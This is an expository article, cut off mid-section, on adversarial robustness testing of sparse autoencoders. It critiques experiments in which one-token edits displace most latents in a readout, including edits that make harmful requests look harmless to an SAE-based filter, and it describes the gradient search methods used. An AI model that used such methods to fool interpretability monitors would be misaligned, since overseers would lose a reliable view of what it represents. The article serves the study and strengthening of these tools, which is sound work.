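# Adversarial Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders and Other Concept-Extraction Tools

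## What does a sparse autoencoder report, and what is an adversarial test of it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal state as a list of active units. Each unit, or latent, has a short descriptive label, such as "French text" or "requests for medical advice". Running a text through the model and the SAE produces a readout, which lists the active latents with their labels. Researchers use these readouts to study how models work and to steer them, and some hope to use them for oversight, to notice what a model is representing before it acts. Oversight requires the readout to stay accurate even when someone wants it to be wrong. An adversarial evaluation tests this by searching for inputs on which the readout fails.

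A latent is one number in a long vector, and its label names a concept, which is a meaning that a person would recognise in the text. Whether the latent follows that concept is an empirical question, and answering it accounts for most of the difficulty in testing these tools.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in:

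x_(i+1) = x_i + (output of layer i)

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector acts as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) gave this picture its usual mathematical form. The stream's value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, written h. It carries information about both the token and the earlier text.

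Individual entries of h rarely have a meaning that a person can identify, and neither do most individual neurons, which respond in contexts with no evident connection. SAEs rest on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, that is, to weighted combinations of entries, and that a network can find these directions without being given the concepts in advance.

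### Encoding, decoding and the sparsity rule

An SAE consists of two equations. The first encodes a hidden state and the second reconstructs it:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. Multiplying it by h and adding the bias b_enc gives each latent a raw score, called its pre-activation. The sparsity function φ sets most of these scores to zero, which produces z. A latent is active when its entry in z is above zero. Each latent also has one column in W_dec, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value in z, sums the results, and adds a constant b_dec to get ĥ, an approximation of h.

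An SAE has a large dictionary of latents, but only a tiny fraction of them are active at once. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's hidden states. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out to label the latents of SAEs in which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

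Training adjusts the matrices so that ĥ comes close to h while few latents are active. These aims conflict, and three common sparsity rules balance them differently. The oldest, ReLU, keeps every positive pre-activation and zeroes the negative ones. That alone does not make z sparse, so training adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' values. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that a latent's pre-activation can be low but still positive when the thing it stands for is absent, and ReLU keeps that false positive. Lowering the bias removes it but also shrinks the latent's value when the latent should be active. Their rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold. It zeroes pre-activations below the threshold and leaves those above it unchanged. TopK, the rule Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest. This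 fixes the number of active latents, so training needs no sparsity penalty.

Four latents with invented numbers show the difference:

| Latent | Pre-activation | After ReLU | JumpReLU threshold | After JumpReLU | After TopK (k = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | −0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

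The same hidden state gives three different sets of active latents, and the rules also respond differently to changes in the text. If a small edit raises C from 0.4 to 1.3 and leaves the other three latents alone, TopK drops B from the readout even though B's own pre-activation has not changed. Under JumpReLU, B is unaffected. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes this coupling between latents under TopK, and for its monitoring experiments it replaces TopK with JumpReLU after training so that each latent can be computed independently. BatchTopK combines features of both rules. As *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of hidden states during training and uses a fixed threshold at inference.

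### How a latent gets its label

Training an SAE does not label its latents. Each latent has only an index until its meaning is inferred from the texts that activate it, and with millions of latents, another language model does this work. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single neurons, using GPT-4 to write the labels. Paulo and colleagues built an open version for SAEs. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked for a short description of the pattern. They put the cost at about $200 per million latents.

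The labels depend on which snippets the explainer model gets. Traditionally, these are the texts on which the latent is most active. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from these texts alone are often clear and specific but fail to cover the weaker activations. Sampling across the whole range of activation strengths can instead make the labels too broad to be informative. The method fails entirely for some latents. One in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description of the input texts predicts when it is active.

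Taken literally, a label means that the latent is active on all inputs that refer to the concept and only on those. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) states this strong claim for neurons. Automatic scoring tests a weaker version. A second model, the scorer, receives the label and some fresh snippets and predicts the latent's behaviour. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues devised, the scorer predicts the strength of activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, it predicts only which snippets activate the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens within a snippet are the ones that activate the latent.

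A label can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every instance of "stop" gets a high simulation score, because finding true cases raises the score much more than false ones lower it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) object in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that when a score is low, it is hard to tell whether the latent is muddled or the explainer model described it badly. Their alternative uses no label. An evaluator looks at five snippets, four of which activate the latent, and picks the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose served as the human evaluators themselves and picked correctly 65% of the time over 56 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. Label scores are also noisy, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) traces more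 of their variance to choices in the scoring pipeline than to the design of the SAE.

### The ordinary evaluations

The standard way to compare SAEs is to plot reconstruction against sparsity. Sparsity is the average number of active latents, written L0. For reconstruction, evaluators often put ĥ back into the model in place of h and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The usual summary is the share of loss recovered:

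(H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

H_orig is the prediction loss of the untouched model, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H_0 the loss with the hidden state set to zero. A score of 1 means that substituting the reconstruction did not increase the loss. This measure makes the SAE look better than it is, because a model with a zeroed residual stream predicts so badly that almost any reconstruction improves on it. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores 0.982, but Gao and colleagues calculate that with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

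Reconstruction and sparsity are in any case stand-ins for what people want from an SAE. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly, by giving every hidden state an entry of its own, and nobody would learn anything from it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore assembled eight metrics and ran them on more than 200 SAEs. One metric is the loss recovered. Another is a version of the detection score, in which a language model sees 14 text sequences per latent, ten of them random, and predicts which will activate it. (If the random ones seldom do, a judge who always answered "none" would be right on about ten of the 14, so middling accuracies mean little here.)

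Two metrics concern concept detection. Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a known concept, such as a profession or a language, from one or a few latents. The absorption metric measures gaps in a latent's coverage. These gaps can arise because training for sparsity encourages an SAE to fold a general concept into a more specific latent, so that fewer latents are active. For example, if one latent already stands for the word "short", the latent for "starts with S" can stay off on that word, even though its label implies that it should be active.

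The other four metrics test disentanglement, meaning whether separate concepts have separate latents. In RAVEL, for example, evaluators alter the latents for Paris so that the model places the city in Japan, then check whether it still says French is spoken there. For the remaining three, evaluators switch off or suppress selected latents. One metric measures whether this removes a misleading cue from a classifier, another whether it impairs recognition of one category without affecting the others, and the third whether it erases hazardous biology knowledge without affecting other knowledge.

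Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the other metrics. They also acknowledge that the metrics built on known concepts test only a small fraction of each SAE's latents, because few concepts have reliable annotations.

All of these evaluations take their texts from web corpora, reviews, biographies or fixed templates. Some intervene on the latents, but none alters the texts to disrupt the readout. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) start from this gap.

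### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), a paper on automated decisions about people, distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial contexts for explanations. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model or a company builds a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, the parties' interests conflict. For example, a bank that must explain why it refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so it has good reason to pick an explanation that makes the decision look hard to challenge.

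Li and colleagues borrow these terms for SAEs, but their adversary is different. In the loan case, the party with something to hide provides the explanation, whereas in their main example the adversary writes the prompt, perhaps to get a harmful request past a filter that relies on SAE latents. The operator who runs the SAE and the reviewer who reads its output may agree about everything. This difference affects how much of the older argument applies to SAEs, because Bordt and colleagues base their pessimism largely on the provider's freedom to choose among many explanations that fit a decision equally well. A prompt writer can change only the text, since the SAE and its labels are fixed. Experiments have to establish whether that is enough to corrupt the readout.

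### Average-case and worst-case tests

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input within a stated limit. Li and colleagues measure it by counting token insertions, deletions and replacements. Their experiments allow exactly one such edit, in which the attack either replaces a token or adds one at the end.

An average-case test draws inputs from some distribution and asks how often the readout fails. The evaluations above are of this kind. A worst-case test asks whether a failure can be found at all within the limit. For a text x with SAE output z, Li and colleagues write it as a search for the altered text x′, with output z′, that moves the output furthest:

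max over x′ of d_z(z, z′), subject to d_x(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d_x is the number of token edits, ε is the limit on it, and d_z is a distance between SAE outputs. The definition of d_z depends on the activation goal, which is whether the attacker targets the whole set of active latents or a single one. The semantic goal, chosen separately, is to move the output either away from the original, as in this formula, or towards the output for a chosen unrelated text.

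The same latent can pass an average-case test and fail an adversarial one. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is active on 95% of the words that start with S. It does well on average, but someone who wants to keep it inactive needs only one word from the other 5%.

The difficulty of the search depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with white-box access has the weights of both the model and the SAE and can compute gradients, which indicate the replacement tokens most likely to move the output in the desired direction. Li and colleagues adapt Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search of this kind that other researchers had developed to make models produce harmful text. It uses the gradients to propose a batch of candidate replacements, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. Anyone can get white-box access to the open models and published SAEs in these experiments, but an attacker would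 be unlikely to have it for a commercial model with secret weights.

In a worst-case test, one successful perturbation proves that the readout can fail within the limit, but an unsuccessful search proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. Published attack figures tend to combine the two kinds of test. For example, Li and colleagues search for the most damaging token at each position of a text, then average the results over all positions and many texts. An attacker who can choose the position would do at least as well as that average, and probably better.

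## Which success criteria concern meaning, and which concern activations?

When someone edits a text, an SAE's readout can go wrong by changing even though the meaning hasn't, or by staying the same even though the meaning has changed. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their paper on adversarial robustness, builds its framework on these two errors. However, its attack scores compare latents and don't measure meaning. A limit on the number of edits is supposed to keep the meaning roughly constant.

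### A true map from text to concepts

The framework starts from a hypothetical map, f_c, that takes any text to its true meaning. This meaning is represented by a vector, c, whose entries give the strength of each concept in the text. Nobody can compute f_c, but it defines a standard outside both the model and the SAE by which a readout can be wrong. Ideally, the SAE's output z and the concept vector c correspond almost one to one, so that each latent stands for a single concept and a small number of latents captures any given concept.

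Li and colleagues then write down two ways for this correspondence to fail:

False change: d_c(c1, c1′) < ε_c and d_z(z1, z1′) > δ_z

Missed difference: d_c(c1, c2) > δ_c and d_z(z1, z2) < ε_z

Here d_c is a distance between meanings and d_z is a distance between SAE outputs. The evaluator must choose the thresholds ε and δ, which mark what counts as similar and dissimilar. A false change occurs when two texts with similar meanings get dissimilar outputs. A missed difference occurs when two texts with dissimilar meanings get similar outputs.

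| | Readout stays the same | Readout changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning stays the same | Correct | False change |
| Meaning changes | Missed difference | Correct, if the new readout fits the new meaning |

These criteria concern meaning, because applying them requires knowing what the texts say. Someone who looks only at the latents can tell a case's column but not its row.

Image classifiers make the same two errors. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes perturbations that change the classifier's answer when a person would keep the old label from those that change the person's label while the classifier keeps its old answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers that are too insensitive still answer 3.

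They also found that protecting a classifier against false changes made it more prone to missed differences. One model was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate on a standard set of handwritten digits under any perturbation up to a stated size. Tramèr and colleagues then built perturbations within that size that changed the digit a person would see. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the examples made by a program and 12% of those made by hand. The guarantee still held because it covered only the stability of the model's answer. An SAE could fail in the same way. If its readout never changed in response to a one-token edit, it would be perfectly stable, but it would give the same readout for "this mushroom is safe" and "this mushroom is unsafe".

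### From meanings to edits

An attacker cannot search through meanings directly. According to Li and colleagues, earlier evaluations usually handled this by picking some concepts in advance, changing the latents in chosen directions, and using trained classifiers to check whether each concept was present. Li and colleagues change the text instead, which requires no list of concepts and is closer to what a real adversary can do, since writing a prompt is much easier than changing a model's hidden states. But without a list of concepts, the test cannot determine whether a readout is true of the text.

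Replacing d_c with the edit distance d_x turns the search for false changes into the untargeted attack, the worst-case search described earlier. This attack maximises d_z(z1, z1′) while keeping d_x(x1, x1′) ≤ ε.

The search for missed differences becomes a search for two texts that are many edits apart but have similar outputs:

min over x2 of d_z(z1, z2), subject to d_x(x1, x2) ≥ δ

In practice Li and colleagues run a narrower version of this second search, the targeted attack. They fix an unrelated text x2 beforehand and edit x1 until its output resembles that of x2:

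min over x1′ of d_z(z1′, z2), subject to d_x(x1, x1′) ≤ ε

They describe the last two problems as equivalent, on the grounds that a text close to x1 must be far from x2. That inference is sound because the number of edits, the Levenshtein distance, is a metric, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes. The triangle inequality then implies that x1′ is at least d_x(x1, x2) − ε edits from x2. But "equivalent" is too strong, because the targeted attack searches only the few texts within ε edits of x1, whereas the broader problem allows any text far enough from x2. A targeted attack can therefore fail even if some other text shares x2's output.

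A more serious gap concerns small edits that change the meaning. Suppose changing one word turns a harmless request into a harmful one, but the readout stays the same. An overseer would badly want to know about this missed difference. The untargeted attack cannot find it because it looks for readouts that change. The search for missed differences excludes it too, because it considers only texts that are many edits apart.

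### Four scenarios and their scores

Both attacks need a definition of d_z, and the activation goal supplies it. At the population level, the distance is one minus the concept overlap ratio:

d_z(z_i, z_j) = 1 − |I_k(z_i) ∩ I_k(z_j)| / k

I_k(z) is the set of the k most active latents in z. Li and colleagues set k to the number of latents that the target text x2 activates. If k is 50 and two texts share 20 of their top latents, the overlap ratio is 40% and the distance is 0.6.

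The overlap ratio comes from older work on attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's prediction. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, a paper on image classifiers, showed that two similar inputs with the same prediction can receive very different attribution scores. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) calls the ratio "top-k intersection" and uses it alongside rank correlation and cosine similarity. Those two measures reflect how much the scores or their order changed, while the overlap ratio depends only on which latents are in the top k. It is the same whether a displaced latent fell to just below the cut-off or to zero, and whether its replacement stands for a closely related concept or a distant one.

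At the individual level, the attacker cares about one latent, t:

d_z(z_i, z_j) = 1 if latent t is active in exactly one of the two outputs, and 0 otherwise

A fall from 9.0 to 0.1 counts for nothing on this measure, while a fall from 0.1 to zero counts as complete success.

Combining two semantic goals with two activation goals gives four scenarios. Li and colleagues count eight settings because they run each scenario in two ways, by replacing a token and by adding a suffix.

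| Semantic goal | Activation goal | What counts as success | How meaning enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | Population | The top-k latents of x1′ overlap less with those of x1 | Through the edit limit |
| Targeted | Population | The top-k latents of x1′ overlap more with those of x2 | Through the edit limit and the choice of an unrelated x2 |
| Untargeted | Individual | A latent chosen for its very high value on x1 switches off, or one chosen for its very low value switches on | Through the edit limit |
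| Targeted | Individual | A latent whose status differs between x1 and x2 takes the status it has on x2 | Through the edit limit and the choice of an unrelated x2 |

All four scenarios apply an activation criterion, since every entry under "What counts as success" describes latents. In the targeted scenarios, the "semantic goal" only sets the direction in which the SAE's output should move, although the name suggests that the attacker is trying to change what the text means.

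The semantic goal has even less influence on attacks at the individual level. Li and colleagues use the same loss function and evaluation measure for untargeted and targeted attacks on a single latent. They use the target text x2 to help pick ten latents to attack, but not in the search that follows.

The scoring also differs. Individual attacks are scored by success rate, since each either flips the latent or fails, while population attacks have no threshold for success and are scored by the change in overlap. The starting overlap therefore matters. An untargeted attack starts at 100%, because the unedited text is compared with itself. A targeted attack starts with the overlap that two unrelated texts already have. In the first version of the paper, unrelated texts shared an average of 31.3% of their top latents in the dataset pairing sentences about art with sentences about science, and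 33.4% in the dataset pairing news titles from different categories.

### How a tiny change can succeed in all four scenarios

A hypothetical example with three latents shows how much an activation criterion can exaggerate a small difference. The SAE uses TopK with k = 2.

| Latent | Pre-activation before the edit | Pre-activation after the edit | Active before | Active after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
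| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.99 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.06 | No | Yes |

No pre-activation has moved by more than 0.06, and the cosine similarity of the two lists is about 0.9998 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). But latents 2 and 3 have swapped ranks, and TopK keeps only one of them. The SAE's output therefore changes from (3.00, 2.05, 0) to (3.00, 0, 2.06), and the cosine similarity between these outputs is only about 0.68. The overlap of the active sets falls from 100% to 50%.

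Suppose that a target text x2 activates latents 1 and 3. The same edit then succeeds in every scenario. Overlap with the original has halved, and overlap with the target has risen from 50% to 100%. An attacker who wanted latent 2 off or latent 3 on has also succeeded. These numbers don't measure whether the readout has become less accurate. If latent 2 is labeled "contracts", latent 3 is labeled "insurance", and the text is about an insurance contract, the readouts before and after the edit are both true but incomplete.

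The size of the reported change also depends on the measure. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares sets of active latents by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents the two sets share divided by the number of distinct latents across both. For the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the Jaccard similarity is one third, while the overlap ratio is one half.

If JumpReLU replaces TopK, with a threshold of 1.5 for each latent, all three latents are active before and after the edit, and no individual attack has succeeded. The population score can still change. If x2 activates two latents, k is 2, and the top two change from latents 1 and 2 to latents 1 and 3.

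The jump in the overlap ratio also makes its gradient useless for the search, because small changes in the pre-activations usually leave the ratio unchanged. Li and colleagues instead get their gradients from the cosine similarity of the pre-activations, and use the overlap ratio only to choose among the candidate tokens. For a single latent, they choose tokens by the latent's rank, because the on/off measure doesn't show partial progress. In one of their examples, replacing "bounce" in the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" with "estate" lifts the chosen latent from rank 9,715 to rank 9.

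### Meaning as a constraint on the attack

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) separates the goal of an attack on a text classifier from its constraints. The goal is what the attacker wants the model to do. The constraints determine which perturbations are allowed, and the paper lists four kinds: preserving meaning, preserving grammar, staying close to the original characters, and not looking suspicious to a reader. A perturbation can satisfy a tight edit limit and still break the constraint on meaning, as when "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line becomes "a winter's day".

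In these terms, Li and colleagues define their goal on latents and limit edit distance, using that limit in place of a constraint on meaning. Two examples from the first version of their paper show why this matters. In one, an untargeted attack adds the programming term "setImageBitmap" to the end of a sentence about philosophical scepticism. The original sentence remains intact, so a readout that no longer mentions philosophy has lost something true. In the other, the original sentence concerns Islamic architecture, and the target sentence concerns autonomous vehicles. The attack could add three tokens, and the search settled on "UAV AMC algorithms". UAV is the usual abbreviation for a drone. The edited text now mentions autonomous vehicles and algorithms, so latents for those concepts should become active, but their overlap with the target text's latents still counts as evidence of a successful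 attack.

Under TopK, it is hard even in principle to separate the loss of a latent that follows from a change in the words from a loss with no basis in the text. A new latent always displaces an old one, as Bolik and colleagues also note, so a correct response to the new words forces some latent for the old words out of the readout. An overlap score counts both kinds of loss the same way.

Older attacks on classifiers show how much a success rate can depend on the constraints placed on the attack. Morris and colleagues examined two attacks meant to preserve meaning while replacing words with synonyms. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the meaning had survived. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, below the proposed minimum of 4. One perturbation changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and counted as a success because the classifier switched from positive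 to negative. When they tightened the similarity thresholds to fit human judgement and added a grammar checker, one attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

These figures do not transfer directly to SAEs, because the attacks, models and goals differ. They do show that even attacks that explicitly check similarity can owe most of their success to edits that change the meaning. The attacks on SAEs have no such check during the search. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. An edit limit has the same problem, because it treats texts as similar when few words differ.

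Li and colleagues separately check the language model after the attack, but the two versions of their abstract describe the result differently. In the 2025 version, they claim that the attacks barely affect the model's outputs. In the version published at the EACL conference in March 2026, they claim instead that the attacks barely affect the model's activations. The first claim rests on a behaviour criterion and the second on an activation criterion. Evidence for either would help show that the SAE is more fragile than the model, but it would not establish whether a reader would say that the text still means the same.

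### Does a small edit make a small difference in meaning?

The link between edits and meaning rests on an explicit assumption. Li and colleagues assume that the concept map f_c is bi-Lipschitz, which means that distances in meaning stay within fixed multiples of distances in edits. With a and b for the two constants, both above zero, the assumption is that for all texts x_i and x_j:

a · d_x(x_i, x_j) ≤ d_c(f_c(x_i), f_c(x_j)) ≤ b · d_x(x_i, x_j)

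The upper bound is meant to ensure that a few edits cannot change the meaning much, and the lower bound that many edits must change it. Li and colleagues motivate the assumption by observing that small changes to a text typically shift its meaning only slightly and gradually.

A single word can reverse a text's meaning, which forces b in the upper bound to be large. "The mushroom is safe" and "the mushroom is unsafe" can be one replacement apart, so b must be at least the distance between their meanings. The bound can still hold, but it becomes very weak. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so if there is a greatest possible distance D between meanings, setting b = D satisfies the bound for every pair of texts, whatever f_c looks like. To support an untargeted attack, b · ε must be smaller than ε_c, the threshold below which two meanings count as similar. No sensible threshold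 meets this condition, because it would have to count the two mushroom sentences as similar in meaning.

Most one-token edits change the meaning less than this, so an assumption that "typically" holds might be good enough for a test with random edits. But an adversarial search keeps whichever edit moves the latents furthest, and if the SAE works at all, edits that sharply change the meaning should be among the best candidates. The search therefore tends to select the edits for which the assumption is least reliable.

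Paraphrases cause the opposite problem. "Nobody has ever fallen ill from eating this kind" differs from "the mushroom is safe" in nearly every token but has much the same practical meaning. The lower bound requires the distance in meaning to be at least a times the number of edits, so a has to be close to zero. If two different texts mean exactly the same thing, no positive a satisfies the bound. The formal definition of the two errors already assumes this never happens, because it works backwards from a concept vector to the text that produced it, which requires each meaning to belong to only one text.

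Three phrases about a flight illustrate both problems. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) includes the pair "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words to describe opposite journeys. If each word is one token, four edits turn the first phrase into the second. It also takes four edits to turn the first phrase into "flights to Florida from New York", which describes the same journey. Because the edit distance is the same whether or not the meaning changes, no choice of a and b can make it tell these two cases apart.

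Such pairs are easy to produce in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 108,463 pairs with high word overlap and had human raters label which were paraphrases. The leading models of the time, trained on earlier paraphrase datasets, scored below 40% on it. Adding the new pairs to the training data raised their accuracy to 85%.

No fixed a and b can satisfy the assumption for all texts, whatever f_c is, if d_c is the L1 distance, a standard choice that sums the absolute differences between the entries of two concept vectors. A map that satisfies the assumption would preserve edit distances up to a factor of b/a, called the distortion. *Nonembeddability theorems via Fourier analysis* proves that no map into a space with the L1 distance can keep the distortion constant as strings get longer, even for strings of zeros and ones. According to *Recovery from Non-Decomposable Distance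 Oracles* (2022), later work raised the minimum distortion to the order of log n for strings of length n. The result has little bearing on the 20 to 25 token sentences in the art and science dataset, because a logarithm grows slowly and the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit.

The experiments also need less than the full assumption. An untargeted attack uses only the upper bound, and only for the small number of edits it makes. A targeted attack also requires x1′ and x2 to differ in meaning, but it doesn't need the lower bound to guarantee this, because Li and colleagues choose x1 and x2 from different subjects. If the edit has not moved x1 far in meaning, x1′ still differs from x2, and paraphrases do not undermine that argument. Both kinds of attack therefore depend on the upper bound, which does little to rule out a change in meaning in cases like the sentence about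 architecture with drones and algorithms added.

Researchers can calculate such a bound, rather than assume one, for a function they can write down. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, do this for convolutional text classifiers, a relatively simple kind of neural network. They compute how much a classifier's output can change per single-character edit, and train classifiers for which this amount is at most one. On a dataset of news articles, they proved for 38.80% of the texts that the classifier was correct and would stay correct under any single edit, and for 13.93% under any two edits. Nobody can do the same for f_c, because there is no formula for it. A proof that a classifier's answer will not change is also useful only where the answer should not change, so someone still has to decide which edits preserve the meaning.

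A better distance between texts would not remove the need for that decision. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if any input x is closer to every input with the same label than to any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the labelling task, because anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by finding the nearest example with a known label. Their proof concerns inputs with a single label each, whereas a text expresses many concepts to different degrees, so it applies to SAEs only by analogy. The analogy is close for any one concept, because a distance that always separated texts containing the concept from texts without it would already be a perfect detector for that concept. An evaluator with such a distance could check the SAE's latent against it directly, without an edit limit.

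## What happens to the readout when one token is changed, and does the meaning survive?

Li and colleagues found on three open models that changing one token in a short text usually displaces most of the top latents in an SAE's readout. They also conclude that the meaning of the text and the model's own state mostly survive the edit, but the evidence for this is weaker because they measured neither directly.

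### The design

The models are Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B from Google and Llama3-8B from Meta. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Llama SAE uses TopK, so a result that holds for all of them does not depend on one sparsity rule. The dictionaries have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. The main results come from layer 30 of 42 in Gemma2-9B, using the largest dictionary.

The text pairs come from four datasets. The attack edits the first text in each pair, and in targeted attacks the second text is the target.

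| Dataset | Text to be edited | Target text | Length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | Harmful request | Harmless request | 10 to 20 |
| AG News | Business headline | Sports headline | 5 to 10 |
| SST2 | Positive film review | Negative film review | 10 to 20 |
| Art & Science | Sentence about art or the humanities | Sentence about science or technology | 20 to 30 |

For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, Li and colleagues kept 200 text pairs with a starting concept overlap ratio below 30%, or below 35% for Gemma2-2B. The low starting overlap leaves targeted attacks room to succeed. Because the filter depends on the SAE, each SAE gets a different set of texts, and figures for different models are only roughly comparable. The texts in each pair are also supposed to be unrelated, but this fits SST2 poorly, since both texts are film reviews that differ mainly in whether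 the critic liked the film.

After each text, they add the words "The previous sentence is about" and take the readout at the last token. The model has to predict the start of a summary there, so the hidden state should contain more of the sentence's overall content than the state at an arbitrary word. Because the added words are always the same, some latents presumably respond to them whatever the sentence was, which would help explain why two unrelated texts can share around 30% of their top latents.

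The results have limited implications for oversight because the readout comes from a single position. In these models, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the text before it, so adding a token to the end of a sentence doesn't change the hidden states or latents at earlier positions. An overseer who collected latents from the whole text would still see those earlier latents, because the attack removes them only from the final readout.

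A text with n tokens gets n + 1 attacks. Each of the first n replaces a different token, and the last adds one at the end. Each attack uses a smooth loss to propose tokens and the discrete metric to select among them. The published figures are averages over the n + 1 attacks. All searches ran on a single GPU, and Li and colleagues expect more computing power would make the attacks stronger.

### How far the readout moves

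On the harmful requests in AdvBench, a targeted edit nearly doubled the overlap between Gemma2-9B's readout and the readout for the harmless target. An untargeted edit cut the overlap with the original text's readout from 100% to between 20% and 30%. Unrelated pairs overlapped about as much, although Li and colleagues selected those pairs for their low overlap. In one example they show with labels, two of the five most active latents were still in the top five after the edit. They report similar trends for the other models, SAEs and datasets.

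For attacks on single latents, Li and colleagues chose five latents for each task. Over 60% of these could be manipulated, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off. These rates depend heavily on how the latents were chosen. The first version of the paper, which used ten latents per task and gave separate figures for every setting, shows this more clearly. The table gives that version's results on the first version of the Art & Science dataset, with the reported drop in overlap for untargeted population attacks converted into the overlap that remained.

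| Attack | Llama 3 8B, token added | Llama 3 8B, token replaced | Gemma 2 9B, token added | Gemma 2 9B, token replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted: overlap left with the original | 10.9% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 20.2% |
| Targeted: relative rise in overlap with the target | 74.5% (three tokens) | 29.2% | 68.8% (three tokens) | 31.9% |
| Targeted: latents switched on | 55.9% | 59.2% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
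| Targeted: latents switched off | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Untargeted: latents switched on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Untargeted: latents switched off | 22.9% | 34.3% | 30.5% | 32.6% |

The high rates for switching latents off all come from targeted attacks, which choose latents that are active on the original text but not on the target text. Untargeted attacks choose the latents with the highest values on the original text, and only 23% to 34% of those could be switched off. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these latents are almost always active. Some could be responding to the phrase "The previous sentence is about", in which case editing the sentence before it should not switch them off.

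Attempts to switch on the least active latents failed every time, in both versions. Li and colleagues say this is probably because these latents are dead, meaning that no input activates them. They conclude that a latent that represents a meaningful concept, and so is neither always on nor always off, is likely to be manipulable. This conclusion is reasonable for the latents they tested, but the targeted attacks drew those latents from the few that one of the two texts already activated, so the rates do not describe the dictionary as a whole.

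The two versions also report different effects from replacing a single token in a targeted attack. In the first version, the replacement raised the overlap with the target by 25% to 32% of its starting value (for Gemma 2 9B, from 30.1% to about 40%). In the second version, the overlap nearly doubled. Part of the gap may come from the second version's different text pairs, which were filtered for low starting overlap. Text length probably doesn't contribute, since short news headlines gave similarly small gains in the first version. The untargeted results are much closer. In the first version, replacing one token left Gemma 2 9B with an overlap of 20.2% on Art & Science and 26.4% on AG News, which is within the second version's range of 20% to 30%.

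### Other layers and other models

The first version also reports population-level attacks at several depths. The table gives averages for attacks that add tokens to the end of Art & Science sentences. The targeted attack adds three tokens, and the untargeted attack adds one.

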